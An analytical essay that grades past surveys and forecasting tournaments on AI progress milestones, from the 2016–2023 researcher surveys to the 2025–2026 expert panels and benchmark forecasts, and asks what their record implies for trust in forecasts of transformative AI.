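In three later surveys, new groups of researchers predicted dates for most of the 2016 tasks. The 2019 group's dates have been fairly accurate so far. The 2022 group gave future dates for things machines could already do, and the 2023 group expected long waits for several software and research tasks that AI managed within two or three years.

### The 2019 survey

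Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences to take a survey. Of these, 296 gave usable forecasts, most of them in September and October 2019. Each person forecast when three milestones would be reached, so a typical milestone received only about 37 forecasts.

The survey asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", not when it would be feasible. This makes the forecasts easier to grade, because graders no longer have to judge what a laboratory could have built. The condition is also harder to meet, since someone has to want to do the task and then publish the result.

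Eighteen of the milestones came from 2016, some with new wording.

| Task | Standard in 2016 | Standard in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| History essay | High grades at high school | Ten pages, with high grades at college |
| Song | Good enough for the US Top 40 | Reaches the US Top 40 |
| Fiction | Novel or short story good enough for the bestseller list | Novel that reaches the list |
| Explaining a machine's moves | Feels concise and complete to a layman | Helps a novice improve at the game |
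| Lego | Non-specialised hardware | Specialised hardware |

All of these became harder except the Lego one. There were also five new milestones: finding a serious flaw in widely used software by reading its code, winning the final of the DEF CON hacking contest, driving better than a typical person, assembling an IKEA chair faster than a typical person, and beating human speed records in open-world video games.

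The median forecast dates for 11 of the 23 milestones have passed. The dates below come from the forecast that combines both question formats.

| Task | 2019 median date | Date met | Arrival ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | October 2022 | – | At least 2.36 | Not met |
| All Atari games | April 2024 | March 2020 | 0.11 | Disputed |
| Find a serious software flaw | October 2024 | November 2024 | 1.01 | Met |
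| Read aloud like a voice actor | October 2024 | May 2022 | 0.52 | Disputed |
| Transcribe speech | November 2024 | September 2022 | 0.58 | Met |
| Group images of unseen objects | May 2025 | 2021 | 0.31 | Met |
| Translate popular languages | Mid-2025 | November 2025 | 1.06 | Met |
| Beat human speed records in open-world games | Mid-2025 | – | At least 1.25 | Not met |
| Phone banking | November 2025 | – | At least 1.17 | Not met |
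| Fold laundry | March 2026 | – | At least 1.11 | Not met |
| College history essay | November 2026 | By the end of 2025 | Below 0.9 | Met |

If the median dates were accurate, five or six of the 11 milestones should have arrived on time. Three did, or five counting the disputed ones, and two more missed their dates by only a few weeks or months. This result is unremarkable, because even if the medians were accurate and the milestones were independent, three or fewer would arrive on time about one time in nine.

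The forecast for the software flaw was almost exactly right. On 1 November 2024, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program. The error was in a version that had not yet reached users, so a strict grader might instead count the Linux kernel flaw that OpenAI's model o3 found in May 2025, which would make the ratio 1.12.

A model could very probably have written a good college history essay by the end of 2025, though the evidence is indirect. In a University of Reading study published in 2024, AI-written answers to psychology exams got better marks on average than students' own, and markers flagged only 6% of the AI answers. Those answers were shorter than ten pages and weren't about history, but models improved a great deal over the following year.

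The 2019 respondents repeated the most confident mistake of 2016, which was to expect AI to beat the best Angry Birds players soon. The half of the sample who gave probabilities put the chance at 50% within one year and 90% within five. They gave the Atari milestone only a 10% chance within a year, but DeepMind announced Agent57 less than six months later.

Of the 12 milestones not yet due, AI has clearly met the Putnam one. The 2019 group had forecast it for 2030, and AI met it in a little over half the forecast time. The 2016 group's answers, combined by the same method, had put it in 2059, so researchers had corrected much of the 2016 group's error before ChatGPT existed. Driverless taxis may also have met the driving milestone early, depending on what counts as a "wide range of driving conditions".

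These results depend somewhat on which forecast is used. Respondents who gave dates put a Top 40 song and the IKEA chair 5.5 years away, which would make both overdue, and laundry ten years away, which would make it not due until 2029. Differences of this size are common when each date is based on so few answers.

### How Alexander graded the 2022 survey

The 2022 survey went back to the original wording. About 6% of its respondents had also answered in 2016, so it was largely a new sample from the same profession.

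Alexander graded its median dates in June 2023. Nine milestones had come earlier than forecast, and none had come on time or late.

| Task | Year met, by Alexander's dating | 2022 median date |
|---|---|---|
| Poker | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group images of unseen objects | 2021 | 2025 |
| Simple Python code | 2021 | 2025 |
| Sort long lists | 2022 | 2027 |
| Factoid questions | 2022 | 2026 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2022 | 2027 |
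| Explain a machine's moves | 2022 | 2031 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2032 |
| High-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 |

Eight of the nine milestones came before the date by which the researchers gave them a 10% chance, and so fell outside the researchers' stated range. That range runs from the 10% date to the 90% date, so it covers only 80%, though Alexander calls it a 90% confidence interval. A well-calibrated group should still see just one milestone in ten arrive before its 10% date.

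Machines had already done the first three tasks in the table when the survey opened, but the researchers estimated that Python code and image grouping were three years away and poker was five years away.

The count of nine early milestones may be too low. Alexander's table for the 2022 survey marks making a video from a new angle and transcribing speech as not done, but his table for the 2016 survey, in the same article, marks them as done in 2021 and 2022 respectively. The 2022 survey's median date for both was 2027. Counting them gives 11 early milestones, including four that machines had reached before the survey.

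The researchers' earliest median date was 2024, for Angry Birds, so no milestone could have been late by June 2023. The absence of late milestones therefore doesn't show how accurate their predictions were.

The researchers also did badly at predicting the order in which machines would do tasks. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected machines to do each task and how soon machines did it. At 0.2, the predicted order accounts for 4% of the variation in the actual order.

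Later results fit this finding. The eight milestones that AI has clearly met since the survey were forecast to take an average of 5.9 years, compared with 6.1 years for the 14 that remain unmet.

### Was it a trick question?

Alexander considers the defence that people who see an old achievement on a list of future ones may assume they have misunderstood the question. Someone who knows that a program has beaten poker professionals might decide that the survey means something harder, and give a date for that. Respondents could answer zero, and a few did, but others may have thought that answer too odd to be right.

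Alexander's reply uses ChatGPT as a test. OpenAI released it about four months after the survey closed, and the graders judged that it met five new milestones: sorting, the three kinds of factual question and explaining moves. No AI system had publicly done these tasks when the researchers answered, so these were not trick questions. Yet the median forecasts were five, four, five, ten and nine years, similar to those for other hard problems.

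This is a good reply, but it is weaker evidence than five separate failures would be, because one product met all five milestones. A researcher who failed to foresee that product would get all five wrong. Two of the five verdicts, on sorting and explaining moves, are also open to dispute.

However, the survey asked what a rich laboratory could build within a year, and OpenAI had finished training the model behind ChatGPT in early 2022, so the tasks were probably feasible already. Most respondents could not have known what OpenAI had in-house, but earlier language models were public, and people who follow the field closely might have guessed that question-answering was less than ten years away.

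The trick-question defence therefore explains some of the answers about poker, and perhaps about Python, but it doesn't rescue the survey as a whole.

### The 2022 dates in December 2026

The results are less one-sided now that six of the median dates from the 2022 survey have passed. Of the four milestones that were clearly still open in 2022, the history essay and factoid questions were achieved early, while Angry Birds and StarCraft are overdue. Image grouping had been achieved before the survey began, and so had Python code, on one reading of that milestone.

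A larger group, 16 of the 32 milestones, had a median forecast of exactly five years, which falls in the summer of 2027. Similarly, 15 milestones had a median of exactly ten years in 2016. Two of the 16, poker and the new-angle video, were already done. Between four and seven of the other 14 have now been achieved. If the forecasts were accurate, we would expect about seven by next summer.

| Status of the 14 milestones | Number | Milestones |
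|---|---|---|
| Met | 4 | Translation, transcription, open-ended questions, Putnam |
| Disputed | 3 | Reading aloud, all Atari games, sorting |
| Not met | 7 | Phone banking, recognition from one image, Atari in 20 minutes, laundry, Lego, imitating an artist, laws of a virtual world |

On the lenient reading, at least two of the disputed milestones had also been reached before the survey. So the five-year forecasts for tasks that were still open in 2022 were about right or slightly too optimistic. Alexander's judgment that the survey was exceptionally poor was fair in 2023, but it was partly a result of grading the survey just after ChatGPT's release, before any milestone could have missed its forecast date.

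### The constant-distance pattern

Alexander suspects that people give whatever number of years sounds reasonable, which would explain the contrast between the surveys. "Six years" suggests that a problem is hard but solvable, in 2022 as much as in 2016. Alexander compares this to Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years away.

If respondents always say that a task is w years away, and it arrives in year T, the arrival ratio for a survey held in year S is

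arrival ratio = (T − S) / w

Alexander gives the example of a task that everyone always predicts is six years away and that arrives in 2023. The ratio of actual to predicted time is 7/6, or 1.17, for the 2016 survey and 1/6, or 0.17, for the 2022 survey, so the 2016 researchers look far more accurate even though neither group knew more than the other.

To measure how far this happened, Alexander compared the median dates in the two surveys. The dates would have stayed the same if researchers had held to their predictions, and every date would have slipped by six years if they had kept predicting each milestone the same number of years away. The median slip was three years.

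That average hides three quite different patterns, which appear when the milestones are grouped by their 2016 forecasts.

| Median forecast in 2016 | Milestones | Median change in date by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 8.5 years | 13 | 5 years later |
| 10 years | 15 | 1 year later |
| 20 years or more | 4 | 19 years earlier |

The constant-distance pattern is strong only for tasks that researchers thought were close. The predicted dates for all 13 of these tasks moved later, and the median wait was five years in both 2016 and 2022. Researchers moved their dates much nearer for the most distant tasks, such as the Putnam competition and a bestselling novel.

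The 2019 survey shows the same split. Of the 18 old milestones, the predicted dates moved later for the five that the 2016 group had expected soonest and earlier for the other 13. Some delay is to be expected, because the 2019 question required a public achievement. Chance also plays a part, since some of the earliest 2016 dates probably came from small groups that happened to be unusually optimistic.

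Zhang and colleagues avoided that last problem for a small sample by resurveying people who had answered in 2016. Nine of them predicted the translation milestone in both surveys. Their median prediction was five years away in 2016 and ten years away in 2019. Across all the milestones that returning respondents dated, the predicted waits grew, and the increase was just statistically significant.

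A constant distance isn't always a mistake. Suppose a task depends on a breakthrough that is equally likely in any year. Then the time already spent waiting carries no information about the time left:

P(T > s + t, given T > s) = P(T > t)

Here T is the waiting time, s is the time already passed and t is any further period. A forecaster who thought such a task was five years away in 2016 should still think it was five years away in 2022 if it hadn't happened by then.

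But the 2016 answers do not describe tasks of this kind. For laundry, the researchers gave a 50% chance by 5.5 years and a 90% chance by ten, so success should have become more likely with each passing year. Interpolating linearly between those points, a robot that still couldn't fold laundry after six years had even odds of managing it within another 2.6. The 2022 group put the remaining wait at five years. Slow progress in robotics could justify the longer estimate, and since the laundry milestone remains unmet, even five years may prove too short.

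Such reasoning can't justify the 2022 forecast that poker was five years away, because a machine had already mastered the game in 2019. In 2016, the median forecast for poker was three years. The researchers had evidently not kept track of progress, and many of them could offer only a round number of years.

### How the forecasts moved in 2023

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues found that the predicted dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average change of one year earlier. Since about 15 months had passed, the average predicted wait fell by more than two years, so this time the researchers did respond to events rather than predict the same wait as before.

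For most individual tasks, the change was small enough to be due to chance. In the fixed-probabilities format, the predicted wait fell by a statistically significant amount for seven of the 32 tasks, while chance alone would produce one or two significant changes. The largest drop was about six years, for writing a bestselling novel, followed by five years for answering questions with no definite answer.

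AI had already achieved four of those seven tasks by October 2023: transcription, the new-angle video, open-ended questions and questions with no definite answer. Part of the shift was therefore a late and incomplete correction, because the correct forecast for these tasks was zero years. Grace and colleagues also compared the forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later, despite the excitement of 2023.

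### The tasks added in 2023

The seven new tasks are a fairer test of the 2023 respondents, because earlier surveys had not included them. One task was to solve one of a list of long-standing open problems in mathematics. The respondents forecast that this would take 27 years, but AI did it in under three, with the Navier–Stokes proof. AI also achieved most of the other six tasks earlier than forecast.

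| Task | 2023 forecast of even odds | Date met | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments | By 2028 | 2025 | Met |
| Fine-tune an open-source language model | By 2028 | Late 2025 | Met |
| Find and patch a flaw in popular open-source software | By 2033 | August 2025 | Met |
| Replicate a published machine-learning study | After 2033 | December 2025 | Disputed |
| Carry out and write up a new machine-learning study | After 2033 | May 2025 | Disputed |
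| Install the wiring in a new house | After 2033 | – | Not met |

Grace and colleagues give the 2028 figure for the first two tasks and say that all but six of the 39 tasks had a 50% chance of being achieved within ten years. Judging by their chart, the six exceptions include replicating a study, writing a new one and wiring a house.

The date for the payment website is approximate. By 2025, services such as Replit and Lovable could turn a written description into a working online shop connected to a payment company. A person still had to open an account with that company, but that is a legal step, not part of building the site. Security is a more serious doubt, because early AI-built sites often had security flaws. Even if a grader waited until the end of 2026 for a more secure site, the milestone would still come before a 2028 forecast.

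There is a closer test of the fine-tuning milestone. In late 2025 researchers in Tübingen began testing whether AI agents could improve a small open-source model's score on a benchmark in ten hours with one powerful chip. The milestone requires only an improvement, and the best agents raised scores far above those of the untuned models, though not to the level the models' developers had reached.

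The evidence for patching software comes from a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final in August 2025, programs working without human help searched widely used open-source projects for flaws that the organisers had planted. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote 11 patches for flaws of this kind. Teams had spent two years building these programs for the task, which the survey's wording doesn't rule out.

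Whether AI has reached the replication milestone depends on whether it may reuse the original paper's code. The survey refers to the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, which lets human entrants reuse the code. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce published results using the original code and data. The Princeton researchers who created it declared it solved in December 2025, after an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95%. Its papers come from several fields, not just machine learning.

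Replicating a study from the paper alone is much harder. When OpenAI tested this in April 2025 on 20 papers from a leading conference, the best agent earned 21% of the marks. On three of the papers, doctoral students earned 41% after two days' work. Agents have improved so much since then that these scores are a poor guide to what they can do now.

The milestone of writing a new study is disputed for a different reason. It requires a paper that meets a machine-learning conference's standard, with no human input after the opening sentence. In May 2025 a paper by Zochi, a system from the start-up Intology, was accepted at the main ACL conference. ACL is a leading venue for language research rather than machine learning, and people had drawn the paper's figures and fixed its citations. This help was minor, and a well-funded laboratory could very probably do without it today.

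AI has therefore done four to six of the seven added tasks in about three years, when the researchers' forecasts implied one or two. This count includes every added task, whether or not AI has done it, so it avoids the selection effect that made the 2022 survey look so bad. But most of the successes came from the same advance in agents that write and run code, so they amount to one or two large surprises.

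Wiring a house is the only added task that is physical. No robot is publicly known to have done it, but the predicted date hasn't passed yet. An electrician has to pull cable through walls, work in cramped spaces and adapt to each building, and a mistake can start a fire. Robots still struggle with unfamiliar objects on a table and are far from being able to do this work, so this may be the only date on the 2023 list that the researchers did not set too late.

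## Did forecasters with precise questions do better?

The surveys might have been inaccurate because many questions were loosely worded and most of the researchers had little practice at forecasting. Since 2022, other projects have asked about exact measures, such as the best score any AI system will have reached on a published test by a certain date. Some have also recruited people with a record of accurate forecasts. Most forecasters in these projects still expected too little progress. The main exception is a group of enthusiasts who forecast one year ahead, and they did well only on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

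### The 2022 tournament

In June 2022, the month AI Impacts opened its second survey, a research group that studies forecasting began a tournament on threats to humanity. It ran until October and involved 169 people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change or nuclear war, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a contest run by a US intelligence research agency (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

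By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
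| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each figure is probably the chance a group gave to a result at least that good or that early. If so, a well-calibrated group's figures would average about 50% over many questions. If the four questions were independent, bad luck would produce an average as low as the superforecasters' about once in 1,000 tries, and one as low as the experts' about once in 25. But all four results depended on the same advance in language models, so bad luck is a more plausible explanation than these odds suggest, especially for the experts.

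Precise wording made these errors easy to see but did not prevent them. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed that same summer seem to have done better on the most similar task, matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition. Their median date was 2027, and AI reached that level in December 2025, five months after the Olympiad result. People who gave AI even odds of doing this by 2027 would probably have given it much more than a 2% chance of winning gold by 2025 at the Olympiad, which is for school students.

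The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but they removed only 0.01 million. The superforecasters were closer on both questions because they expected less change, which is also why they did worse on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

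Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Political experts had done similarly badly in the long-term study that Grace and colleagues cited in 2017. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to questions about rare events that didn't happen and quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

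### The expert panel

In June 2025 the same institute began a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, staff at AI companies, economists and policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the public also take part. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, compared with about 16 minutes for AI Impacts' whole questionnaire. They also gave written reasons for their answers, so haste is less likely to explain their errors.

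Experts underestimated early progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on its hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

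However, the hard set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on that article. The forecast of 14% therefore amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. The forecast was clearly too low, but a gap of about three problems is less dramatic than five years of expected progress in a few weeks.

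The panel's forecast for FrontierMath is stronger evidence. The problems in this benchmark might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by then. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

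| Measure | Panel's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey |
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The third measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best result was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed on 11 May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That was already above the public's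 median forecast for the end of the year and close to the median forecasts of the experts and superforecasters.

These cases probably make the panel look worse than it is, because a forecast for 2030 can be shown wrong in 2026 only if it was too low. For example, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from 0.27% in late 2024. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel, expected only 2.2%, because of regulation and the time it takes to expand from city to city. If Mayland is right, the experts were too optimistic, but these cases don't yet include that error. The question about work tasks doesn't have this problem because its date has passed, and the panel's error on it was modest.

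### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, 277 of the experts and 58 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help solve one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof less than a year after the survey closed.

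The question has not resolved yet, and the part about 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no". Mayland explains in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview by the Forecasting Research Institute, that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution. The institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so a proof published in September 2026 cannot qualify before September 2028. The only problem solved earlier, the Poincaré conjecture, was recognized seven years after publication.

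Mayland noticed the rule and gave only a 2% chance for 2027, which will add 0.0004 to his Brier score. The median expert's 10% will add 0.01. Someone who foresaw OpenAI's proof but overlooked the rule and answered 90% would add 0.81. This question was more precise than AI Impacts' version, but the precise part concerned a prize committee's procedures, so a good score on it is weak evidence of a person's understanding of AI.

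The forecasters' written reasons are more informative than the score will be. Those who gave low chances often argued that the Millennium problems need new concepts and that AI could only apply known techniques. Many also noted that mathematicians had solved just one of the seven problems in 25 years. One expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from having anything serious to say about the problems.

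People who gave high chances often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Mayland called this statement the biggest influence on his forecast of 40% by 2030, which was about twice either group's median. A rival's AI solved the problem about 20 months after Hassabis's statement.

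The panel came much closer than the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. Todd reports that the researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. A straight line between the panel's figures for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in 2037 or 2038, even with the two-year wait. Metaculus users came closer still. In Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), 14 forecasters gave a median of December 2033 for a solution published in a journal. In isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), 230 people put the chance at 38%.

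This is the best evidence that practised forecasters and better-designed questions help. But the panel's question set an easier condition than AI Impacts' because it also counted proofs in which AI only gave substantial help. The panel also answered about eight months later, just after AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, a breakthrough the surveyed researchers had not seen when they answered.

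People can also disagree about what an exact test measures. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the statistician Nate Silver once predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two years. In July 2026 the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, its own test. If so, Silver was much too cautious. Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores all came from a single exercise in 2024. The company has an interest in the answer, but comparing new models with old human forecasts does leave room for doubt.

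### The AI Digest survey

The most accurate forecasts of benchmark scores came from volunteers. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict where several measures of AI progress would stand at the end of the year. It recruited most participants through posts on X and its newsletter. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the results from the 421 participants. The last column below shows the median forecast rise divided by the actual rise, so 1 is perfect and lower numbers mean that progress was faster than forecast.

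| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast rise ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
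| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 8.9 |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Those for OSWorld and Cybench were too low by about 13 and 20 percentage points, so the usual summary of this survey as "about right on benchmarks" is a little generous. These errors are still much smaller than those in the 2022 tournament. Four of the five results were above the forecast, but two of them were so close to it that they are hardly evidence of bias.

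Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen participants gave. On Cybench, some had ignored the existing trend and judged the problems hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because these would suggest that their models could help hackers. On SWE-Bench Verified, scores stalled near 80%, and nobody seems to know quite why. Participants had sensibly expected companies to train their models for the test and scores to climb quickly towards the maximum.

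The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the real total was about $6.4 billion. But many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. The group overestimated the rise in public concern, expecting several times the increase that occurred.

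Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The participants' Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time, but this is based on only three questions. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI stopped rating that danger in April 2025.

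That was the only one of the survey's 11 questions without a verdict, whereas seven of the 32 milestones from 2016 are still disputed. Exact wording makes forecasts easier to grade, though not necessarily more accurate.

### Todd's ranking of forecasters

In a review published on 24 October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. One of the groups was the AI Futures Project, whose April 2025 scenario *AI 2027* imagines AI automating its own development in 2027.

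| Group | Todd's judgment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Far too slow | 50% on FrontierMath by 2030 |
| Superforecasters | Far too slow | $90 billion combined revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026; it was $100 billion by July |
| AI experts | Too slow | 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 |
| Todd himself | Too slow, but better than most | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 |
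| *AI 2027* | Among the most accurate | Events moved at 70–90% of its pace |
| AI company leaders | Slightly too fast | Things they expected in 6 months took 6 to 18 |

The public's place near the bottom is well supported, since educated members of the public also scored far below both the experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. The gap between experts and superforecasters is less certain. Experts did better on AI in that tournament, but on the newer panel the two groups usually give similar answers. Their median forecasts for a Millennium problem by 2030 were 20.4% and 20.5%. The superforecasters' median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute found that between mid-2025 and spring 2026 the superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's importance more than the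 experts did.

The evidence for ranking company leaders highly is weaker. They rarely give probabilities, and they don't answer a fixed list of questions, so a reviewer has to choose which remarks to count. Todd's rule for them also implies larger errors than "slightly too fast" suggests. If something expected in 6 months takes 18, the arrival ratio is 3, which is worse than for any overdue milestone from 2016. The leaders' errors look small mainly because their forecasts were for the near future.

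*AI 2027* made numerical predictions, so its record is better documented. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on those measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the preliminary figure to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but the result is unflattering, since they had predicted faster progress than occurred. Their revenue prediction, however, was too low. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

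Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he gave considerable weight to the chance that it would return to the older, slower trend. Second, he misjudged how benchmark scores rise. While scores are low, steady progress tends to multiply them rather than add a fixed number of points. Doubling a score of 2% four times brings it to 32%, while adding two points four times brings it only to 10%. Extending the trend as a straight line therefore predicts far too little improvement, even if progress does stay steady.

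Todd's review covers a period of unusually fast progress, and most of its examples concern software, mathematics and revenue. A similar review of forecasts about folding laundry or playing Angry Birds would have shown the pessimists to be more accurate. He also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

### Enthusiasm or a short horizon?

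Unlike the other groups, the AI Digest participants had chosen to take part in a survey advertised to people who already followed AI news, and they forecast only one year ahead. Either difference could explain why they did better on benchmarks.

The participants were an unusual group. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters thought HLMI had more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as human extinction. Nearly three-quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Some were skilled forecasters. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th.

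AI Digest's volunteers and the expert panel both forecast scores on FrontierMath, which offers a way to separate the two explanations. Around the start of 2025, the volunteers' median forecast for the end of that year was 40%. When Todd joined the panel in August 2025, he forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of its members. Most of the panel therefore gave a lower figure than the volunteers for a later date, even though they were looking about 16 months ahead instead of 12 and had more recent results to go on. A short horizon can't explain that difference, so it's probably due to the kind of people who answered.

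News during the survey doesn't explain it either. OpenAI announced its o3 model while AI Digest was still collecting answers, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard forecast after that announcement. The news must have helped them, but the panel's members could also have known about it.

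The volunteers' advantage more likely came from following benchmarks closely enough to know how quickly scores had been rising than from believing that human-level AI was near. People who expected HLMI after 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it sooner, and if anything slightly better. However, 90% of all participants expected it by 2040, so the survey included few real sceptics. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which expects very fast progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, but the project named only those who agreed to it, and people who did badly may have preferred to stay anonymous.

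Short horizons probably help too, since a trend has less time to change in one year than in three, but they don't guarantee accuracy. The same volunteers got revenue wrong by almost half over the same horizon. The panel forecast LiveCodeBench Pro scores for both 2026 and 2030, and AI reached both figures soon after the survey closed, so even the 2026 forecast had a large error. The 2030 scores are still unknown, so it is hard to say how much the horizon matters.

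The volunteers' optimism also suited 2025, the year they were forecasting. They correctly expected a large rise on every benchmark, though they overestimated the rise on SWE-Bench Verified, where progress slowed. If AI progress had been slow that year, the cautious panel would probably have been more accurate, as the superforecasters were on hydrogen and carbon capture.

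## How far should the record change trust in forecasts of transformative AI?

Transformative AI is a loose term for AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Most forecasts of it concern AI that can do all or most human work. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, because no such AI exists. The accuracy of the milestone predictions is indirect evidence of how far to trust them, because the same group of researchers made both sets of forecasts in the same questionnaire.

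### Current forecasts

Forecasts of human-level AI now range from next year to after 2100. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers, who gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. Adamczewski combined the answers to the two questions and got a 50% chance by 2073.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a narrower kind of AI. It would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

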